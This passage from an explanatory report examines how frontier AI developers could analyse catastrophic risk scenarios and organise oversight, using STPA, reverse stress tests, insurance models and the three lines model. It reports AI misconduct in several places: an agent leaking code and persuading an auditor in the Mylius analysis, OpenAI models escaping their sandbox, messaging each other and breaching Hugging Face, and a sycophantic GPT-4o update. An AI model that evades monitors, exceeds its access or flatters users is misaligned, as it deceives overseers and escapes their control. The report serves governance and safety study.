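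In another invented example, a $10 billion disaster that happens once a century has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing this risk will understate it by an average of $70 million a year.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. If the underwriters' figure were ten times too high, the formula would still count the analyst's lower figure as an error. The model allows for random mistakes in the underwriters' view of losses but assumes they average out to zero.

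Carpenter and colleagues discuss overestimation separately, as "hyperanxiety". They accept that an exaggerated story could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason, and that an analyst who never considered the story would avoid this mistake. Their remedy works only if the underwriters become more doubtful as the stories become more extreme, which they assume in their model.

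It also assumes that catastrophes arrive at random and at a constant rate, that the average loss is finite, that rounds of speculation are independent, and that the decision-maker is risk neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks tend to cluster and that a damaged power grid would also harm transport and financial markets. They also say that some scenarios should stay secret, because an AI system working against its overseers might choose an attack that nobody had imagined. But secrecy would make it harder to pool scenarios, which is a main purpose of the exercise.

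The proposal describes storytellers and underwriters learning from each other over time, but the formal model leaves this learning out. The model's rule for stopping is to continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. This rule would be difficult to apply because someone would have to put a value on a scenario that no one had thought of yet.

### Who would write the stories and set the prices

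The Agency could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body. Carpenter and colleagues mention RAND and MITRE, two American research organisations, as examples of institutes that could generate scenarios, and leave the detailed design to another paper. They see a case for treating new scenarios as a public good, because a good scenario is useful to every developer and insurer, which leaves no single company with enough reason to pay for it.

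Finding underwriters may be harder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says ordinary insurers are unlikely to set up an institution solely to price and reduce catastrophic AI risks. It suggests encouraging frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators eventually did, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide cover through a joint association if they don't. Such a mutual could serve as the Community.

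However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing only up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and calls anything much larger all but uninsurable. Insurers have good reason to estimate carefully when they will have to pay for their mistakes. But no insurer would have covered the full loss from an engineered pandemic, so underwriters assessing one would have little of their own money at stake. Carpenter and colleagues say that insurance is not the aim in itself, but they give no other reason to expect underwriters to be as careful in such cases.

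### Scenarios that nobody listed

Any method that assigns probabilities to listed scenarios assigns none to unlisted ones. Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 review of five developers' frontier safety frameworks. They argue that the risks people can describe are neither a complete list nor a representative sample, and that developers should estimate the total risk, including the part they haven't foreseen. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and they believe that building artificial superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely cause a disaster.

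This objection is to incomplete lists, and Collman and colleagues want more numbers. They suggest that a developer could state a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. They say even a rough guess would be useful, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% have very different practical implications.

Their suggestion is reasonable, but the guess can easily outweigh the analysis. If the developer in the example estimated the probability of the blackout at 0.26% and added 1% for unforeseen routes to a disaster of the same size, the guess would make up almost four-fifths of the total, and better modelling of the four steps would barely change the result.

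Carpenter and colleagues would reply that organised storytelling reduces what the list leaves out. They claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. They accept, though, that some events will stay off any list, and that practice at imagining disasters could make analysts overconfident about the events they haven't listed. Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic framework for working through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and for tracing harms back to their causes. This should catch more than a brainstorm would, but in September 2026 they still listed coverage of the possible risks as an open question.

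*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) presents a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. The idea comes from counting animal species. In the classic version, published in 1953, I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next animal seen would belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions turned up 20 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next session would show a new kind would be about 2%.

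Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how often further testing would reveal a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it falls below a chosen level. They tried the method on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind of failure.

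This can replace guesses with measurements for ordinary failures, but it helps little with catastrophes. A developer would need about three million sessions without a new kind of failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below one in a million per session. At that rate, a system with a million sessions a day could still produce a new kind of failure daily. The method also needs test tasks that resemble real use in a known way, which developers cannot guarantee when attackers adapt or when a model behaves differently during testing. Nor can a developer tell from records of agent sessions that its safety teams are short-staffed.

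Li and colleagues also concede that their method does not account for how much harm each failure does. If an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm.

### Harm with no upper limit

Collman and colleagues observe that most human projects can do only limited harm. A collapsing bridge, for example, will not kill a billion people. They put the upper bound on harm from frontier AI at the extinction of all life on Earth.

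This causes trouble for any method that multiplies probability by loss. If someone assigns an infinite loss to extinction, every developer with any chance of causing it has the same infinite risk, and the calculation cannot distinguish a careful company from a reckless one. The expected loss can also be infinite when every possible loss is finite. If disasters ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that the expected loss is finite.

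Counting only people alive today would keep the loss finite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would then amount to 8,000 expected deaths. But many people would object that this gives no weight to future generations. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, in which a regulator assigns an enormous loss to one imagined event and bans the technology. They want analysts to also consider how humanity would respond to the threat, which is sensible but doesn't make the average loss finite.

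Touzet and colleagues would not rely on probabilities alone for the worst harms. All five industries they studied combine estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers should likewise have to prove that the probability of some harms is zero. They acknowledge that nobody can currently prove this for frontier models, whose internal workings even their developers do not fully understand. They call for research into systems that would allow such proof. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who took the requirement literally could not approve any model capable of such harms.

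A limit on probability seems more workable. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody has to calculate an average loss to apply them. A developer could likewise estimate its yearly chance of causing more than a million deaths, which is a number between zero and one even if the average loss is infinite. Like a reverse stress test, this estimate starts from a fixed loss. But it also has to include routes to that loss that nobody listed, and for those the developer has little more than the kind of guess that Collman and colleagues propose.

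## Putting governance breakdowns into the scenarios

Scenario writers can easily overlook routes to disaster that run through the company itself. Frontier safety frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated capability. People who write scenarios about a model's capabilities or about outside attackers examine the "if", and usually assume that staff will run the test on time, report the result and hold the model back. In the blackout example, that assumption would have hidden the short-staffing that accounted for almost all the risk.

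*Organizational Risks*, a chapter by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), describes several accidents of this kind. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, by which time the space race had largely ended. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. Neither organisation was under much pressure from rivals, so AI developers can't expect slower competition to remove the problem. In an early AI accident that did less harm, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly reversed the sign of a training reward. A model meant to write uplifting text learned to write hateful and sexual text instead, and nobody stopped the run overnight.

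### The four stages of STPA

STPA, which Koessler and Schuett encouraged AI companies to try, is one way to include such failures in the analysis. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. A controller is any person, team or program that directs something else. It receives feedback and has a picture of the situation, called a process model, which may be wrong.

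Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a company that uses an AI agent for its own research. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and it can edit the company's code and browse the web. The case comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), in which Tomek Korbak and four co-authors outlined an argument that safeguards could stop such an agent from leaking secret code even if it tried. The analysis has four stages:

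1. Choose the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius lists six losses for the company, including damage to its reputation and breaches of the law, and concentrates on the loss of intellectual property. The main hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Turning it round gives a constraint: the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Here it includes the developers who use the agent, a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down, several monitoring programs, and a human auditor who inspects suspicious work.
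3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each order, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it in force for the wrong length of time. For example, the blue team could fail to shut the agent down during a leak, or could do it too late.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a sound order would have no effect.

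### What Mylius found

In one loss scenario, the blue team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist, and decision-makers underestimate the harm a leak would do. The agent keeps working and the leak succeeds. An analyst who looked only for broken components would miss this scenario, because every alarm worked.

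In another, the agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless. This requires a channel through which the agent can influence the auditor and an auditor who is open to persuasion. It is more likely to work if nobody rotates the auditors or checks their decisions.

Mylius concludes that the safety case would give more assurance if it addressed several of these causes. The comparison is a little unfair to Korbak and his co-authors, who did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The demonstration used a published description rather than a real company's systems, and worked through only four unsafe control actions. It shows that STPA can cover a software bug and a manager's lack of authority in the same analysis, but does not show that STPA would find more than a well-run workshop.

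Somewhat better evidence comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in the services. Doing the analysis at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary service failures, but the analysis took little staff time. Mylius recommends a similar pilot at AI companies, with one or two people studying a single threat.

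### Adding leaders and regulators

Mylius defines the system as the whole company but lists only teams and individual staff as controllers. The research leaders who resist the shutdown appear only as a source of pressure on the blue team, so the analysis omits the orders those leaders might give.

Mylius does suggest widening the scope to senior leadership, regulators, incident reporting hubs and suppliers of computing power, since all of them may be able to affect how an incident turns out. Companies could also share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans. The paper does not carry out this wider analysis. For a chief executive and a regulator, the questions from the third stage might produce entries like these:

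| | Chief executive approves a release | Regulator orders a model's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Order not given** | Nobody approves or refuses, and the model goes out on the planned date | The regulator knows of a danger but waits for the company to act |
| **Order given wrongly** | The chief executive relies on a summary that omits a failed test | The order covers the public product, but the company keeps using the model internally |
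| **Wrong time** | Approval comes before the tests finish | The order comes after thieves have copied the model |
| **Wrong duration** | The approval stays valid after engineers change the model | The regulator lifts the order before anyone has checked the repair |

In the fourth stage, the analyst asks what each of them believed at the time. If the chief executive thought the model had passed, the analyst has to find out who wrote the summary and what that person knew.

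STPA produces a long list of unsafe orders but does not identify which are plausible. In a reverse stress test, analysts can take one entry as the endpoint and look for believable ways to reach it. The top-left entry in the table is a good first choice.

### A reverse stress test of an invented developer

Calder, an invented company, tests each new model on 50 hacking tasks. Under its framework, Calder can release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model solves 10 or fewer. Testing takes six weeks. The testers report to a manager, who reports to the head of safety, the only person with formal power to halt a release. If the head of safety does nothing, Calder releases the model on the planned date.

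At the failure endpoint, Calder has released a model that can solve 14 of the 50 tasks. The model has only ordinary safeguards, and nobody decided to accept the extra risk. No one has been hurt yet, and the company can still withdraw the model.

The endpoint includes the lack of a decision. Calder has crossed its own limit without noticing, or without admitting it. If the chief executive had read the score and agreed in writing to go ahead, the problem would instead be how much risk Calder's leaders are willing to take.

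Suppose first that the tests finished late. The report at the launch meeting gave a score of nine, just inside the limit. The score was low because the testers had finished only 32 tasks. They had four weeks instead of six because training overran by two weeks and Calder had already announced the launch date. Nine out of 32 is 28%, the same rate as 14 out of 50, so anyone reading the report could have spotted the problem by calculating the rate. The early sign is that testing gets shorter from one model to the next while launch dates stay fixed. To prevent this failure, Calder could count every unfinished task as solved. The score would then have been 27, and the launch would have had to wait.

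The failure could also happen when the tests are complete. The testers finish on time and report a score of 14 to their manager, who suspects that the model saw the answers to four tasks during training. Without those four, the score would be 10, which is within the limit. The manager orders a second test with fresh tasks and writes "results under review" in the weekly summary. The second test, completed a week after the release, confirms the score of 14.

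The manager was wrong to hold back the result while checking it, though the suspicion was reasonable because models do sometimes see test answers in training. Calder could watch for results still under review as a launch approaches, or for long periods in which the head of safety receives no bad news. The control is a program that sends any score above 10 to the head of safety and to someone outside the safety team on the same day. The manager could add a note explaining the doubts but could not delay the message.

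In the remaining case, the warning reaches the top of the safety team and the release still goes ahead. Perhaps the head of safety is on leave, and the deputy isn't sure whether a deputy can halt a launch. Or the head of safety halts it, but the chief executive verbally reverses the order because engineers have promised better safeguards within two weeks. The chief executive regards this as a scheduling matter, and the minutes record only "launch confirmed". This is close to Mylius's delayed-shutdown scenario.

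Calder could have spotted this weakness from a launch date on which nobody with the power to halt was at work, or from earlier halts that executives reversed without written reasons. It needs a named deputy with the same power. It also needs a rule that a reversal takes effect only after the chief executive has sent the board a note with the score, the limit and the reason for going ahead. (Real companies differ in who holds the power to halt.)

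Calder cannot calculate how likely most of these problems are, but it could rate how vulnerable it is to each route, as Koessler and Schuett suggest. It is highly vulnerable to late tests and to the manager's silence, because it has no control against either. The chance of a gap caused by leave is easier to estimate. If the head of safety is away for four weeks a year and launches fall at random, about one launch in 13 will happen during an absence. The problems also make one another worse, since late tests leave less time to repeat a doubtful result or find a missing executive.

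All three routes depend on the rule that Calder releases a model unless somebody stops it, so in a fault tree this rule would be part of every minimal cut set. Calder should therefore change the rule first and release no model until a named person has signed a statement giving the score and the limit. The change is easy to make, but a person who signs many statements may stop reading them, so Calder would still need the other controls. Counting unfinished tasks as solved also gives managers a reason to set fewer tasks, so the people responsible for the launch should not choose the tests.

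### Three events at OpenAI

Calder's failures are invented, but some recent events at OpenAI resemble them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the update had done well in standard tests and user trials, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

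The testers' doubts were part of the release decision, so this case is closer to the overruled head of safety than to the warning that stopped at a manager. But Calder's reverse stress test would have missed it, because the company had never set a threshold for the model to exceed. To include such cases, an analyst could add a second endpoint in which a released model does harm that no test covered.

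The 2026 incident better fits the scenario in which a warning fails to reach senior leaders. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. The models were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the first security response, on 5 July, did not know about the models' message board or how much it mattered.

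In its technical report, OpenAI describes another missed chance. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the models were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The models' activity crashed the service in early July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. In STPA's terms, a needed order was not given in June, and the pause in July was too short.

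OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Stopping is now the default after the most severe alerts, as it is under the new rule for Calder. Responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

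Critics put more weight on people's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points to staff decisions at every step, including whether to supervise the model and how soon to resume testing. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply to his questions insufficient, complained that the company had not released the logs, and said the reply revealed significant security errors. Hugging Face's chief executive was less critical, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes his belief that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

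The account of who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at the company's offices, but its purpose was to study how the models behaved. Calder's endpoint would have missed this incident too, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A better endpoint would include use inside the company.

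Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the safety case that Mylius analysed. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

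The researchers dispute this. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate. He said OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual. Wang said the company told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that she had been given access for recruiting, that IT had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so.

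OpenAI has not published specifics, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. Neither side describes a warning that failed to reach a decision-maker, so this is not an example of Calder's silent manager, but it could make such a failure more likely. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and no longer know where the line is. Korbak and colleagues are not neutral, but even a justified dismissal could have this effect if the remaining staff don't know what the offence was. After any such dismissal, a developer should check whether staff are raising fewer concerns, though a drop could also mean there is less to report.

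### Why staff may leave their leaders out

An analyst at Calder who writes down the last route has to describe the chief executive reversing a safety order. The chief executive may decide the analyst's pay and, under a rule like the PRA's, could be among those who approve the finished test. The company's lawyers may also object, because a document that predicts how an executive will ignore a warning could be used against the company in court if an executive later does so.

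Fear can't fully explain why executives are left out. Mylius was on a research fellowship outside the AI companies and still left them out of the control structure. People seem to think of leaders as setting the system's rules rather than as a part of the system that can fail.

Governance breakdowns are easier to write about when the company is imaginary. In a story from *Organizational Risks*, a chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives are unconcerned, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After a hacker uses the model to attack a bank, the officer asks to delay the next one, and the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns but cannot criticise the company in public because of a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and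 biological secrets.

Calder's signature rule would not have prevented this, because the risk officer did sign. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, and a culture in which people can discuss risks without fear of retribution. Auditors who don't report to the chief executive should find it easier to write about the chief executive's mistakes, but this helps only if the board is willing to read their reports.

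STPA itself offers some protection. If analysts ask the same questions about every controller, describing a bad order from the chief executive is routine and accuses nobody. This requires including the chief executive in the diagram, which the company could mandate in advance. Korbak and colleagues also ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would make it safer for staff to test such a scenario with people who don't work for the chief executive.

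A government could also place its own people inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines 10 to 12 federal examiners working permanently at a developer called Unicorn AI, with access to test results and records of "who escalated what to whom and why". Because they are there every day, they would notice if an evaluation that used to take six weeks now took two, which is the early sign of Calder's late tests.

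The story illustrates the advocacy group's own policy proposal, and Unicorn is a very cooperative company. When government testers find that its model has crossed a threshold, Unicorn submits a plan and stops using the model internally, as its own framework requires. The story covers the possibility that Unicorn's leaders might refuse in one sentence, which mentions emergency powers. So even outside writers, who had no jobs at the company to lose, did not examine a failure by its leaders in detail.

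A regulator could deal with the reluctance more directly by choosing the failure that companies must explain. The European Central Bank's exercise worked this way, so no banker had to suggest that the bank might lose so much capital. An AI regulator could likewise give every developer Calder's endpoint and ask how it came about. Companies might still give explanations in which only junior staff make mistakes. To prevent that, the regulator could also specify one of the events leading to the failure, for instance that the chief executive had read the warning before the release.

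## Who should run the analysis inside the company

A regulator can choose the failure to analyze, but someone at the company has to work out how it could happen. The people who built the model understand it best, but they have the strongest reasons to want it released. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests that AI companies address this conflict by adopting the three lines model, which banks and many other large companies use to divide risk work between the people who take risks, the people who question them and the people who check on both.

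### The three lines

At an AI company, the first line of defense is the researchers and product managers, who build the models and also have to manage the risks. Schuett lists scenario planning and wargaming as ways they could find those risks, so under this proposal they would write the scenarios. Responsibility passes up through their managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between two, because that would weaken it.

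The second line helps and challenges the researchers. It includes a risk management team under a chief risk officer, and usually the lawyers and compliance staff. In a scenario exercise, they could provide the method and the training. They could also question the results, for example by asking why a workshop's eight routes to model theft all began with a foreign spy.

The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that reports to the board of directors rather than management. Auditors would check whether the workshop took place, whether a manager deleted anything from the findings, and whether the company made the changes it promised. Schuett would also have them look for ways staff could get round a policy. They would not have to judge whether a scenario about nerve agents was realistic. The board needs these checks because its non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their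 information from the executives they oversee.

Auditors would have been useful at Calder, the invented developer whose test manager withheld a bad score until after the release. Calder's risk managers would have read "results under review" in the weekly summary and had no reason to worry. Schuett reports the same complaint from other industries, where risk managers may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An auditor with access to the test logs could compare the date of each score with the date the head of safety heard about it.

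Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Companies that used it have had scandals, though they may have applied it badly. The evidence for internal audit on its own is slightly better. A survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units. But an audit may lower the risk managers perceive without lowering the actual risk.

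Schuett argued for auditors at greater length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), because dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, and because developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. Schuett also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an auditor who can't recognise a bad practice won't report it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should conduct audits. It treats staffing as a balance between information security and independence, since a company can more easily trust its own employees with confidential information about a model, but an outside firm is less vulnerable to pressure from the chief executive.

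### Five possible owners

Each of the people or bodies that could own a scenario exercise has a conflict of interest and lacks some of the necessary knowledge.

| Owner | Case for | Conflict of interest | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and safety teams | They know what the model can do and how the tests work | They want their own work to look good, and they would have to describe their managers' mistakes | What executives have promised investors or customers about launch dates |
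| Chief risk officer | One person answers for the whole process and can call on every team | The chief executive can usually dismiss the officer | Technical problems that researchers have not reported |
| Internal audit | It reports to the board, so it can criticise the chief executive | If auditors write the scenarios, they end up checking their own work | How frontier models work, since few auditors specialise in AI |
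| Board risk committee | The board can replace the chief executive or change the company's plans | Directors may have approved the strategy that causes the danger | Most of what happens between meetings |
| Outside body | Its staff have no careers to protect at the company | It may depend on the company for access or future work | Internal habits and plans, unless the company gives it wide access |

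The research and safety teams have to take part, because they are the best judges of whether a model could get past a filter or persuade a human reviewer. Safety staff seem the better choice to lead, since finding problems is their job. In 2022, before developers published frontier safety frameworks, Schuett advised against giving them the risk managers' role, because technical safety and policy teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety teams now run many of the tests that determine which safeguards a model needs, so they are already doing risk management. But a safety team writing scenarios would therefore have to imagine that its own tests were wrong.

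It seems best to divide the work by the steps of a reverse stress test. The board's risk committee would choose the failure to work back from, so that no employee has to suggest it. The chief risk officer would run the workshop, and researchers and safety staff would supply most of the routes to that failure. Auditors would compare the written result with what people said at the workshop, then send it to the board without going through the chief executive's office. An outside reviewer could look for missing routes.

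This is a lot of organizational structure for one workshop, and critics often complain about the cost of the three lines model. A small developer could manage with less. For research labs without an audit team, Schuett suggests giving at least one person an auditor's responsibilities.

### What experts thought in 2023

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what AGI labs should do and received 51 responses. About half of the respondents worked at such labs. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Six of the statements bear on who should assess risks and when:

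| AGI labs should... | Average score |
|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| assess risks before training a powerful model | 1.6 |
| have an emergency response plan and practise it | 1.6 |
| have a board risk committee | 1.4 |
| have a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management | 1.3 |

Almost all the experts (98%) agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. They gave weaker support to the roles that would oversee or check these assessments, though still well above "somewhat agree", which counted as 1. A chief risk officer and a board risk committee scored close to the average of 1.39 across all 50 statements, and internal audit scored slightly below it. The experts also rated outside audits of a lab's governance (1.3) lower than outside audits of its models (1.8).

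Some respondents may not have known much about corporate risk management. A quarter answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, a standard term for managing all of an organisation's risks together. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was higher because the statements were short and abstract. The survey had no questions about who should carry out the assessments or what a lab should give up to do them. Based on public information, AGI labs did not seem to have any of the three oversight bodies in the table at the time of the survey.

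### OpenAI's advisers can recommend but not refuse

In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's safety framework created two bodies for this work: a dedicated Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety measures and decisions, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Leadership already made the final decisions, and the board could reverse them.

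The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this chain of decisions. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest danger level for hacking ability.

OpenAI maintains a threat model of severe harm for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework does not specify who writes the threat models, but the Safety Advisory Group has to approve them. For each release that the framework covers, the group also reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do.

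This is close to the challenging role in Schuett's model, but the group is not very independent. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints OpenAI leaders to it for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chief executive or designee can also reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster".

This rule makes sense for urgent repairs, which a committee that cannot agree should not be able to hold up. But it also covers ordinary releases, and the framework has a separate fast track for emergencies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by seven experts for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. That would help, but probably not much if leadership still chose the members.

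Above leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the committee when leadership rejects the group's advice. Calder's rule would fill this gap, since it required the chief executive to send the board a written note before overruling the head of safety. OpenAI's decision-making rules also give no role to internal audit. Employees can report violations and, within limits, ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This makes concealment harder but depends on somebody asking.

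The position of the Preparedness team is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and split its work by subject among existing teams, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different subjects. Constantin was concerned that no single team now has a view of all the risks.

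This matters for scenario analysis because some of the worst scenarios involve more than one risk area. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the company's safeguards and undermine its control of every other risk. A cybersecurity team might study the break-in without considering how it would affect the biological safeguards. Jain could assign someone to look across all three areas, and the Safety Advisory Group could refuse to approve threat models that don't account for the other areas.

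In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A scenario with 200 deaths therefore meets this definition but not the Preparedness Framework's, so analysts need to know which document their analysis is for. OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios but again doesn't say who writes them. The directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes, and the legal department oversees changes to the framework. For more detail on who approves a release, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

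Responsibility during training is more spread out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made three teams (safety, security and research) responsible for its 30-minute pause rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not name one person who must act. Schuett quotes a criticism of the three lines model that applies here: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." OpenAI could test for this problem by asking each team separately who would trigger the pause.

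### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, gave much of the responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards were good enough, and they shared their decisions with the board. The officer also received reports of broken rules and had to tell the board about the most serious cases.

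If the company names an officer, staff know whom to warn. But Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Schuett uses that post as an example of an executive with ultimate responsibility for the first line. Kaplan was therefore responsible both for research and for helping to decide whether its products were safe. He would have understood the evidence better than most risk officers, but might have found it harder to delay the work.

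Anthropic's policy called for internal teams to give feedback on the reports that went to the two decision-makers, and this feedback was supposed to provide the challenge. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety techniques and arguments. In 2025 the team reviewed a company report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and METR wrote an outside review. The team is the closest any of the three developers comes to the challenge that Schuett wanted, although it examines arguments about models more than the conduct of executives. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company's framework with commitments to outside audits.

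The institute's reviewers found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. They recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits. The reviewers had Google DeepMind's survey answers as well as its published documents, but the company may have such a body without having described it. The uncertainty would be more dangerous if staff shared it. At Calder, a launch went ahead because a deputy did not know whether deputies had the authority to stop it.

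Google DeepMind has an advantage over younger developers because its parent company, Alphabet, already has an internal audit function. Schuett advised large technology companies to give some of their existing auditors responsibility for AI risks rather than build a separate department. Those auditors would still need to learn about societal harm, which Schuett thought such teams often neglected.

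### Outsiders with desks inside the company

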